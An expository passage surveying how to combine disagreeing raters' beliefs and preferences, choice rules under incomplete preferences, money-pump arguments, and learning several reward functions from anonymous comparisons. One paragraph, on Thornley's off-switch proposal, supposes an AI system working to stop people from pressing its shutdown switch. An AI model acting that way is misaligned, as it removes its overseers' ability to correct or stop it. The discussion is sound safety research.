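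Surprisingly, a condition about shared beliefs also determines how to combine different ones. The proof starts with an event to which everyone assigns a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between a bet on the event and a bet against it with the same prizes, so the group must be indifferent too, and must therefore also assign the event a probability of one half. The proof then uses the rich supply of events to extend this result to all probabilities.

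With equal weights, the group values both relief and sedation at 0, so it finds the drug exactly as good as no treatment. Suppose the drug also has a side effect that each rater values at −1. Both raters still expect to gain 5, but combining their average values with their average beliefs gives an expected value of −1. Howard Raiffa discussed a similar conflict in 1968, in which experts give their utilities and probabilities separately. He thought it was right to follow the averages, even against the experts' unanimous advice.

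However, people may assign an event the same probability only because each has different private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to the restricted principle. In an example from Mongin, 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then say how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the other person must also have drawn one. Someone who drew a black ball answers 90%. If both answer 10%, both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even and their shared answer is far too low.

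The problem disappears once the two hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other saw. Raters who check different sources and never see each other's verdicts can't do this.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, allow beliefs to differ but require that a single belief could justify everyone's preference. They reason that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so people who trade because of incompatible beliefs can't all be right. The drug fails this test. It would pass if both raters valued relief at 10 and sedation at −10, and one put the chance of relief at 60% and the other at 80%, because both would still expect to gain if they agreed on 70%.

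### Agreement under every plausible belief

Danan and colleagues instead allow each rater to be unsure of the facts, as in Bewley's model. Each rater has one utility function and a set of plausible probability distributions. The group has to follow a preference only if every rater holds it under every distribution that rater finds plausible. If raters' values are diverse enough, the group satisfies this principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the raters' functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and it uses only probability distributions that every rater with a positive weight finds plausible.

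They illustrate this with a European climate policy. Suppose the French government thinks that the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. If both governments have positive weight, European decision makers may use only probabilities from 40% to 50%.

When all the raters' sets overlap, spurious unanimity can't arise. If everyone gains under all the beliefs they find plausible, everyone gains under a belief they share, and the drug could never meet that condition. But the result gives overconfident raters a lot of power. A rater with one precise belief and a positive weight forces it on the group, however uncertain the others are. If the French range were only 10% to 30%, the sets would not overlap, and the group would have to exclude one government or violate the principle.

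For such cases, Danan and colleagues propose a weaker principle. It applies only when all raters have the same preferences over the possible outcomes and over lotteries between them, and it requires the group's probabilities to lie in the convex hull of all the raters' sets. In the climate example, this allows anything from 10% to 60%, even with the narrower French range. For the two raters who disagree about the drug, it allows a chance of relief from 20% to 80%. If rater 1 has a weight of 0.6 and rater 2 has 0.4, the drug is worth between −1.2 and 1.2 to the group, so the group does not rank it against no treatment.

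Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed a similar criterion in 2014 because they worried that psychological biases distort people's beliefs. According to *Robust Social Planning* (2025), their planner prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every belief in the convex hull, so the ranking is incomplete. If the duelists' utilities count equally, a duel is worth 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so this criterion ranks it below no duel even though both men want to fight.

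The weaker principle still lets a group discard doubts that everyone has. Suppose two raters both value relief at 10 and sedation at −10. One puts the chance of relief between 40% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 60%. Neither can rank the drug against no treatment, but the group may keep only the 80% figure and approve the drug. Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply their dual principle to cases with shared tastes. Since neither rater finds the drug at least as good as no treatment, the group must not either, so it must keep a probability below 50%. Neither rater finds no treatment at least as good as the drug, so the group must also keep a probability above 50%, and it remains undecided.

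### Separate questions for facts and values

If a rater only marks the better answer, we can't tell whether the choice comes from beliefs or values. The table shows what two raters expect from the drug in four cases. In all four, rater 1 prefers relief and thinks it 80% likely. The last column shows what both raters would expect if a clinical trial convinced them that relief was 70% likely.

| Rater 2 compared with rater 1 | Before the trial | After the trial |
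|---|---|---|
| Same values, same belief | +6 and +6 | +4 and +4 |
| Same values, thinks relief 20% likely | +6 and −6 | +4 and +4 |
| Opposite values, same belief | +6 and −6 | +4 and −4 |
| Opposite values, thinks relief 20% likely | +6 and +6 | +4 and −4 |

Before the trial, the first and fourth cases produce the same ratings as each other, and so do the second and third. The trial resolves the disagreement in the second case and creates one in the fourth. Developers who have only the overall verdicts can't tell which case they are dealing with, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind won't help.

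The people collecting ratings could instead ask each rater how likely each outcome is and, separately, how good it would be. They could then check the factual answers against evidence, or give more weight to experts, without overriding anyone's values. Differences in values would still produce a set of utility functions, but all of them would be used with the same probabilities or the same set of probabilities. The Pareto principle is much more plausible in that setting.

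Raters may be unsure about facts or values, and Karni and Vierø (2020) show in *Comparative Incompleteness* how to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same prizes but known odds. In the model with sets of both beliefs and utilities, the range of odds at which a person can't choose is exactly the range of probabilities the person finds plausible, whatever the prizes. For tastes, they compare a lottery with known odds to sums of money and record the range of sums at which the person can't choose.

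Asking separate questions takes more of the raters' time and requires a list of outcomes that covers what matters to them. Mongin notes, for example, that a bridge may redirect trade in ways nobody considered when forming a preference. His urn example also shows why asking raters for probabilities is not enough. Developers would also need to ask what evidence each rater relied on, or let raters see one another's answers and revise their own.

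## Choosing among options that the raters do not rank alike

A group with an incomplete preference still has to choose something. In the running example, the raters agree only that C is better than D. This rules out D but leaves open the choice among A, B and C.

### Keeping several options

The most permissive rule, which decision theorists call maximality, keeps every undominated option, meaning every option that no other beats in the joint preference. Here it keeps A, B and C. With finitely many options and no cycles, at least one option is always undominated, so incompleteness alone never leaves a group without a defensible choice. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) similarly concludes that the small-improvement test need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveals one only if the preference is complete. With a complete preference,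 the same judgments would make "equally good" intransitive.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, for people who are unsure of the probabilities. It keeps only options that have the highest expected utility under at least one probability distribution they consider possible. For a panel, weightings of the raters can replace the distributions. If the weights add up to 1, A is worth 10w₁ + 7w₃, B is worth 10w₂ + w₃ and C is worth 4. A is best when rater 1 has all the weight, and B is best when rater 2 does. For C to be best, A and B must each be worth at most 4, so their sum must be at most 8. That sum is 10w₁ + 10w₂ + 8w₃, which equals 10 − 2w₃, so rater 3 would need all the weight, but then A would be worth 7. C is therefore never best, and Levi's rule keeps only A and B.

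Levi's rule would allow C if either A or B were removed. Rater 2 prefers C to A, and raters 1 and 3 prefer C to B, so C would be best under some weighting in either case. Levi's rule therefore requires comparing all the options together, whereas maximality compares only two at a time. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these two rules with a third in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The third rule chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. All three reject an option if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in a closed convex set.

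Levi's rule also depends on whether weighted averages of the raters' utility functions count. Suppose every rater gave a fifth answer a score of 6. No rater would rank it first, since raters 1 and 3 prefer A and rater 2 prefers B. But with equal weights it averages 6, while A averages only 5.7. A version of the rule applied only to the raters' own functions would therefore reject the fifth answer, while a version applied to all weighted averages would keep it. Adding the averages doesn't change the joint preference, so only the second version depends on that preference alone.

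### Lotteries that beat a compromise

C seems like a natural compromise, so it may be surprising that no weighting favors it. The explanation is that a lottery over A and B is better for everyone. With a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of B, the expected scores are:

- Rater 1: 0.55 · 10 + 0.45 · 0 = 5.5
- Rater 2: 0.55 · 0 + 0.45 · 10 = 4.5
- Rater 3: 0.55 · 7 + 0.45 · 1 = 4.3

All three are above the 4 that C gives. The same is true of any lottery over A and B in which the chance of A is between 50% and 60%. So if the group can use lotteries, C is now dominated, and maximality rules it out too.

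This is an instance of a general result. With finitely many options, an option is best under some weighting exactly when no lottery over the options gives every rater a strictly higher expected score. The proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. Call the option x. One player picks a lottery p to make the smallest gain over x as large as possible, and the other picks weights w to make the largest weighted gain as small as possible. The theorem says that the two arrive at the same number:

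max over p of minᵢ [Σ p(y)uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)] = min over w of max over y of Σ wᵢ[uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)].

If this number is positive, some lottery beats x for every rater, and every weighting makes some option better than x. If it is zero, no lottery beats x for everyone, and some weighting makes x best. (It can't be negative, because the first player can always pick x itself.)

For C the number is 0.375, because every rater scores C at 4 and the best lottery has a lowest expected score of 4.375. That lottery gives A a chance of 9/16 and B a chance of 7/16. The weighting most favorable to C gives rater 1 a weight of 0, rater 2 a weight of 3/8 and rater 3 a weight of 5/8, which makes A and B worth 4.375 each. If all the raters had scored C at 4.4, it would be the best option under that weighting, and no lottery could beat it for every rater.

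A language model can easily carry out such a lottery, since it normally samples its answers at random. If the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already take rater 1's attitude to risk into account, and rater 1 prefers the lottery even though it may produce B, which is worth 0 to rater 1, instead of a safe 4. Anyone who defends C must argue either that the lottery is not available or that the scores do not measure preferences over lotteries. The second argument is often plausible, because raters usually judge single answers rather than gambles.

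### Rules that pick one option

Other rules usually select a single option. Maximizing the lowest score selects C, whose lowest score is 4, compared with 0 for A and B. If lotteries are available, this rule instead selects the lottery with a 9/16 chance of A. Maximizing the average score selects A, whose average is 5.7.

In his model of incomplete beliefs, Truman Bewley proposed keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution in the set. For a panel, this means switching only when all the raters prefer the alternative. A panel that starts with D switches to C and stays there, while one that starts with A or B keeps its answer. The outcome therefore depends on the starting answer, so whoever picks it has a lot of influence.

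A system can also ask a person to choose. If it discards D first and offers only A, B and C, the person's choice never contradicts a unanimous verdict. But raters 1 and 3 would choose A and rater 2 would choose B, so the result depends largely on who is asked. Picking a rater, or one of several trained models, at random spreads influence over the result among them. Asking is most useful when the person can find out something the raters didn't know, and it takes a lot of time if a panel disagrees about five pairs out of six.

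| Rule | Choice without lotteries | What must be comparable across raters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep undominated options | A, B, C | Nothing |
| Keep options that are best under some weighting | A, B | Nothing, if every weighting is permitted |
| Maximize the lowest score | C | Levels of the scores |
| Maximize the average score | A | Units of the scores |
| Keep the status quo | A, B or C, depending on the start | Nothing |
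| Defer to a person | That person's choice | Nothing |

The last column matters because each rater's preferences determine that rater's scores but not their zero point or unit. Doubling rater 2's scores changes the answer with the highest average from A to B, as before. Adding 5 to all of rater 2's scores leaves the answer with the highest average unchanged but changes the lowest scores. Rater 2's scores become 5, 15, 9 and 8, so the lowest scores are now 5 for A, 0 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. The answer with the highest of these lowest scores is now A instead of C, although nobody's preferences have changed.

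Neither change affects the first two rules. Doubling rater 2's scores doesn't affect Levi's rule because it is equivalent to giving rater 2 more weight, and the rule already covers every weighting. Levi's rule does depend on the raters' scales once the group restricts the weights. For example, if every rater must have a weight of at least 0.28, B is no longer best under any permitted weighting, and only A remains. But such a minimum is meaningful only if the raters' points are comparable.

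*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (2018) compares maximality, E-admissibility and the maximin rule in a similar way for uncertain probabilities. There, one person's utilities stay fixed, so the problem of comparing scores, which is specific to groups, doesn't arise.

### Completing the preference

A group could fill in all the missing rankings instead of choosing a rule for each menu. Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler proposed doing this in two stages in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010). They describe one decision maker with two preferences, the first incomplete and the second complete. The first contains only the rankings that the decision maker could convince others are right. The second contains rankings that others could not convince the decision maker are wrong.

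The first preference works like Bewley's, and the second ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. Two conditions connect them, and Danan's two-stage rule for panels uses the same two. Consistency requires the second preference to keep every ranking in the first, and caution requires it to favor a certain outcome over an uncertain act when the first doesn't rank the two.

If a panel permits all weightings, this procedure gives the order C, then D, then A and B tied. D therefore ranks above A, although two of the three raters prefer A, one of them by seven points. This result comes from the caution condition and is not required by the joint preference. A group less worried about the worst case could reasonably reject that condition.

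Hill suggests another way to complete a preference, by relying only on beliefs that the decision maker holds with enough confidence. As the stakes rise, fewer beliefs qualify, so the choice becomes more cautious.

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that no way of completing a preference is neutral. They measure a person's well-being by an equivalent income, which is the income that would make life with perfect health and social relations as good as the person's actual life. People who can't rank some of these comparisons have a range of equivalent incomes instead of a single figure. Under the axioms that Burone and Decancq propose, a well-being measure must have the form

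(1 − α) · lowest value + α · highest value,

for some α between 0 and 1. The axioms do not determine α. One of them already assumes that a rise in the highest value can offset a fall in the lowest at a constant rate, so the theorem's simple formula is partly built in. A more complicated formula would still require someone to decide how much the two ends of the range count.

Their survey of 2,050 Dutch adults shows that the decision affects who counts as worst-off. About 26% of respondents said they could not rank their own life situation against some alternative. Only 42% of the people in the bottom tenth by lowest value were also in the bottom tenth by highest value. Two thirds of the people put in the bottom tenth by the lowest value, the seemingly cautious measure, had answered "Don't know" to some comparison. Many of them were there because their range was wide rather than because their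 income was low.

The survey concerns indecision within individuals, but the same formula can be applied to the lowest and highest scores on a panel. A and B both range from 0 to 10, so each is worth 10α, while C is worth 4 whatever α is. C comes first if α is below 0.4, and A and B tie for first if it is above. Because the formula uses only the lowest and highest scores, it treats A and B alike, although rater 3 scores A at 7 and B at 1. Burone and Decancq also consider ranking one case above another only when it ranks higher for every α. That avoids choosing α, but it leaves some cases unranked again.

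### The money pump against incompleteness

A group that leaves options unranked may also end up worse off after a series of choices. The standard money pump works on cyclic preferences, but a variant due to Ruth Chang works on incomplete ones. Suppose the group has C and someone offers B in exchange. The group may accept, because it does not rank C above B. Someone then offers D for B, and the group may accept again, because it does not rank B above D. The group now has D, although every rater prefers C to D.

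This pump doesn't force the group to lose anything, because the group could just as well keep B when it gets the second offer. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs a pump that he thinks a rational agent can't escape. Suppose every rater counts a small fee as a loss of half a point. The group starts with C and knows that it will receive up to four offers in turn. Accepting one ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves the group with C.

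| Offer | Result of accepting | Scores of raters 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | C minus one fee | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Second | C minus two fees | 3, 3, 3 |
| Third | B | 0, 10, 1 |
| Fourth | B minus one fee | −0.5, 9.5, 0.5 |

Gustafsson reasons backward from the last offer:

1. At the fourth offer, the group cannot rank C against B minus a fee, so neither choice is irrational.
2. At the third offer, refusing could lead to B minus a fee, which is worse than B. It could also lead to C, which is not better than B. A cautious group therefore accepts and gets B.
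3. At the second offer, the group expects to get B if it refuses. It cannot rank B against C minus two fees, so again neither choice is irrational.
4. At the first offer, refusing could lead to C minus two fees, which is worse than C minus one fee. It could also lead to B, which is not better. The group therefore accepts, and pays a fee for the C it could have kept for free.

The second and fourth steps use a principle of precaution, which rules out taking a path that could end worse than the alternative and couldn't end better, if the later choices leading to the worse ending would not be irrational. Gustafsson defends the principle with the simpler pump. Swapping C for B and then B for D is irrational as a sequence, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The second swap can't be, because C is no longer available by then and the group doesn't rank B above D. So the first swap must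 be irrational. Whether it is rational can't depend on what the group does later, so it is irrational even if the group keeps B.

This argument also matters for transitivity, independence and continuity, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms all assume complete preferences. They therefore don't apply to a group whose preferences are incomplete.

### Remembering what was turned down

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that an agent can avoid these losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the simpler pump, a group that gave up C for B would then refuse D. In the longer one, a group that has refused B would also refuse B minus a fee and keep C, so it can safely refuse all four offers.

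The policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the policy ruled out some option z and forced the agent to take a worse option y. The policy rules out z only if z is worse than some option x that the agent turned down earlier, so by transitivity y is also worse than x. If every remaining option is worse than x, an agent who foresaw this would not have turned down x.

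Gustafsson considers a similar reply, that an agent sticks to its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. He accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but denies that it does. At the fourth offer, the only reason to refuse B minus a fee is that B was available earlier. B is gone by then, and he regards its loss as a sunk cost, so he sees nothing irrational in deviating from the plan.

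The disagreement is about whether past options can matter to a rational choice now. Gustafsson's position is plausible for a person who asks what they have reason to do at the moment of choice. But Thornley asks whether capable AI systems will end up with complete preferences, and for that question the policy only has to be possible and useful. A developer can make a system keep a list of the options it has turned down, even if rationality does not require one. Money pumps therefore give developers little reason to make a panel's preference complete.

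*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) turns this reply into a formal rule. At each step, the agent chooses any still-acceptable plan that no other still-acceptable plan beat earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never knowingly ends up with something worse than it could have had, even when it is uncertain about future events. The proof doesn't require preferences to be transitive, only that no cycle includes a strict preference. It therefore also covers a 90 per cent rule on any panel where that rule produces no cycles.

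However, the agent's memory can make it behave as though its preference were more complete. After swapping C for B, the group has to refuse D, just as it would if it preferred B to D. The researcher John Wentworth objects in a comment on Petersen's article that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had a complete preference. This is a problem for Thornley's proposal to make AI systems safe to shut down by giving them no preference about whether someone presses the off switch. If the system settled on a plan in which nobody presses the switch, it might work to stop people from pressing it.

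Petersen replies that a predictable action need not reveal a preference. If a mule can't rank hay against water and starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. For options that the agent did not foresee, Petersen gives a lower bound on the number among which the choice stays arbitrary. If the options can be sorted into classes so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class, that number is at least the number of classes. In the running example the classes are {A}, {B} and {C, D}, so the choice among A, B and C always stays open. But such classes exist only if comparability is transitive. It isn't transitive when every rater prefers one answer to two others whose order they disagree about, which must be common on real panels.

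### Would a committee trade its way to a complete preference?

Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system with incomplete preferences needn't waste anything, and that it can be thought of as a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw the first claim and credit the counterargument to Nate Soares. In their example, two people share a pizza and swap its topping only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both can gain by agreeing in advance to give up these vetoes.

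The same thing can happen with the raters, where D is mushroom, B is anchovy and C is pepperoni. Suppose the panel starts with D or B, each with probability 1/2, and then gets one offer, which is equally likely to be B or C. The panel's vetoes work like Bewley's status quo rule. The panel replaces D with C, but raters 1 and 3 veto replacing D with B, and rater 2 vetoes replacing B with C. It ends up with B half the time, C a quarter of the time and D a quarter of the time. If all three raters give up these vetoes, it ends up with B half the time and C half the time. They then get C in the quarter of cases where they would have had D, so every rater gains a quarter of a point on average.

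If C is offered twice as often as B, giving up all the vetoes would make B less frequent, and rater 2 would be worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If the panel always swaps D for B but swaps B for C only half the time, B is as frequent as before, and C again replaces D. They argue that such a gain is possible whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. A panel can therefore keep gaining by agreeing to rank more options, until its preferences are complete enough for a single utility function to describe them.

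In a comment on the article, Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule and not from incompleteness. The committee could instead reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and then choose arbitrarily among the rest. In the example, a committee that planned before it knew its starting point would find the same gain with this rule. If the members can't foresee the trades, they won't notice the loss, so it gives them no reason to change their preferences.

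Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that following Thornley's rule looks like gradually completing the agent's preferences. Thornley responds to the first point by treating uncertain future trades as lotteries. He partly concedes the second because an agent following his rule may not object to completing its preferences, so it is hard to guarantee that they will stay incomplete.

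Thornley shows that giving a complete preference from the start to an agent that won't plan ahead doesn't always help. Suppose the agent faces one of two equally likely sequences of choices. In the first, choosing A over B means missing a later chance to get an improved A, and in the second, choosing B means missing a later chance to get an improved B. The agent has a 50% chance of missing the improved option whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or picks at random.

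The minimax result explains why both sides are partly right. It applies to plans as well as options, because plans can also be mixed. If no mixture of plans beats a given plan for every rater, that plan is best under some weighting of the raters. A panel that follows such a plan therefore acts as though it had chosen weights, as Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests. But the joint preference doesn't determine these weights, and the panel can use different ones for a later problem it did not foresee. If it does foresee the later problem, both problems belong to one larger plan, and the same weights have to work for both.

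The members may fail to trade even when trading would benefit them all. Wentworth and Lorell note that the members need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Commenters add that contracts can be costly to negotiate, that private information can prevent mutually beneficial deals, and that a later trade can't reverse some choices, such as letting one member die to save another.

Raters usually submit their judgments and leave, so a developer would have to write the contract for them. Many contracts benefit every rater but divide the gain differently. When C is offered twice as often as B, swapping B for C half the time gives each rater about 0.17 points. Swapping 40% of the time still benefits all three, but rater 2 gains about 0.37 points and rater 1 only 0.03. The unanimity relation does not rank either contract above the other.

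## Learning several reward functions from raters' comparisons

Every rule so far started from the raters' utility functions, but developers usually have only comparisons, often with no record of who made them. They can fit one reward function, several reward functions, or a distribution over reward functions to these comparisons.

### What one reward model does to disagreement

The usual way to fit one reward function r is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability

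exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, a rater is equally likely to choose either option. The chance of choosing x rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. The model accounts for raters' mistakes but not for differences in what they want.

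Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters want different things, this method ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The result assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

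To see why it holds, let p(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y. At the best fit, no small change in r(x) makes the data more probable, which requires

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y).

Both sums run over all answers y, and the comparison of x with itself counts as one half. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each answer, even if its prediction for every pair is wrong. The left side rises with r(x), so an answer with more wins gets a higher reward.

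In the running example, A gets 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 points, B gets 0 + 3 + 0 = 3, C gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and D gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The fitted function ties A with C and B with D, although two of the three raters prefer A to C and D to B.

| Pair | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 75% |
| A over C | 67% | 50% |
| A over D | 67% | 75% |
| C over B | 67% | 75% |
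| D over B | 67% | 50% |
| C over D | 100% | 75% |

C's lead over D is exactly as large as A's, even though the raters unanimously prefer C to D but not A to D.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If rater 1 claims to prefer D to C, C drops to 5 points and A wins alone. The lie also hides the fact that every rater prefers C to D, the only comparison on which they all agree.

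Borda count ignores how much is at stake for each rater. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts low-income users badly. Mentioning it would give higher average utility, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. As before, doubling rater 2's scores changes that order without changing any comparison. They add that ignoring intensity can be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

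The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In the running example, C ranks above A if D appears more often than A and C do on average, because every rater prefers C to D, but only two prefer A to D. If D appears less often, A ranks above C. Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Borda count put the third of the four possible replies first, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it second or third. A modest change in how often each reply appeared put a different reply first.

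Developers can keep a single reward model and train it to score two answers further apart when raters agree more about which is better. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) require the preferred answer's score to lead by a margin that is 1 if raters are unanimous and 0 if they are evenly split. In the example, the margin is 1 for C over D and 1/3 for every other pair. Since their datasets mostly had one rater per pair, they had the language model Llama 3 70B cast ten votes on each pair. They compared the reward model's predictions with three people's estimates of how others would vote. On 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. This is a modest gain on a small test, and the model still ranks every pair, including those on which raters disagree.

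### More than one number per answer

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to single-valued reward even as a model of one person. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. These options are good and bad in such different ways that the person may think neither is better, yet not think they are equal. A single number per option cannot represent that judgment.

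They suggest several alternatives, including a vector-valued reward, which gives each answer several numbers, one for each kind of value. If each number is one rater's score and the vectors are compared entry by entry, this is the multi-utility representation of the unanimity relation. Another alternative is an interval-valued utility, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each answer. If an answer counts as better only when its whole interval lies above the other's, this rule also ranks only C over D in the running example.

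But intervals don't show which rater gave which score. Suppose answer E is a slightly worse version of A that every rater scores one point lower, at 9, −1 and 6. Comparing the score vectors rater by rater correctly ranks A above E, but comparing the intervals leaves them unranked, because A's interval, from 0 to 10, overlaps E's, from −1 to 9.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention conditional preference networks, which record preferences that hold other things being equal and can depend on circumstances, such as a preference for short answers to simple questions. They warn that any replacement for reward functions must be compact. A list of all pairwise preferences could represent every gap in the preferences, but it would be enormous and give no guidance about a new answer. A handful of reward functions is compact, and each function can score answers that nobody has rated.

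They go further and propose that AI systems follow norms that the people affected have agreed on for each role, instead of aggregated preferences. On that view, a better model of what raters want isn't enough to determine what a system should do.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn several reward functions at once from anonymous comparisons. An ensemble consists of k reward functions with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For each pair of answers to a prompt, let q(x, y) be the total weight of the functions that score x above y. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if q(x, y) always equals p(x, y), the share of raters who prefer x. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if

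average of (q(x, y) − p(x, y))² ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers drawn from the original language model.

In the running example, rater 1's function with a weight of 2/3 and rater 2's with a weight of 1/3 are perfectly calibrated. Rater 3's function isn't needed, since it gives the same order as rater 1's. The best single function follows the majority and is off by 1/3 on five of the six pairs, so its average squared error is 5/54, or about 0.093. The weights are shares of people, so unlike those in Harsanyi's theorem, they don't depend on the raters' scales.

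Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with m answers where the share of raters preferring each answer in every pair is known exactly. A small ensemble always exists, however. Carathéodory's theorem about convex hulls implies that m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions are enough, which is seven for four answers.

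Finding calibrated ensembles is hard because it is hard to decide which shares are possible. For example, the earlier bound on cycles implies that if everyone's ranking is transitive, it can't be that 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. With more answers there are many subtler restrictions. A fast way to find calibrated ensembles would give a fast test of whether given shares are possible. Applying that test repeatedly would solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backward.

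**How many functions are enough.** The number of reward functions needed for approximate calibration doesn't depend on the number of raters, prompts or answers. If we draw k raters at random and give their reward functions equal weights, then on a pair where a share p of all raters prefers x, the share among the k has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same bound holds for the expected average over all pairs, so at least one draw has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). An average squared error of ε thus takes at most 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up. For example, 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't give a way to find these functions, because nobody observes the raters' own reward functions.

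**Removing outliers.** A calibrated ensemble might include functions that most raters would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues define a function's disagreement score as the chance that it disagrees with a random rater about a random pair. For any β of at least 2, they call a function an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest achievable score plus (β + 1)√ε. They prove that outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), and that removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

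This guarantee is strong only if raters mostly agree. Suppose calibration is perfect, the average majority is 95% and the lowest score is 5%. With β = 11, functions that score above 55% have at most 10% of the weight. But if the average majority is 74%, as in one of the paper's datasets, the lowest score is at least 26%. Even a function that always matches the minority scores only 74%, which is less than three times the lowest score. No function therefore counts as an outlier for β of 3 or more, and for smaller β the theorem allows outliers to have more than half the weight.

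### Training and testing an ensemble

Since an exact solution is out of reach, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the observed shares instead of on majority votes, with σ(r(x) − r(y)) as a smooth stand-in for its vote.
2. For each pair, compute the residual, which is the observed share minus the ensemble's share.
3. Train a new reward model to match the residuals.
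4. Add it to the ensemble, choose all the weights again to minimize the error, and return to step 2.

The third step focuses on pairs the ensemble gets wrong and can neglect pairs on which all raters agree. Suppose the first model ranks the answers A, C, D, B. Its residual on C and D is zero in either order. If the training data contain the pair in both orders, fitting both zero residuals pushes the second model toward scoring C and D equally, although every rater prefers C. Choosing the weights again can reduce this effect but cannot change the second model's ranking.

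Observed shares are also noisy. If raters split two to one on a pair, the share among three randomly chosen raters has a variance of (2/3 · 1/3)/3, or about 0.07. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same constant to every ensemble's expected error. With enough comparisons, the ensemble with the lowest measured error is therefore close to the best one, but its measured error is too high.

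They tested the procedure on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Average judges per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

The experiments used eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B for each dataset. The benchmark was the best possible single reward function, which sides with the majority of raters on every pair. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this benchmark on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

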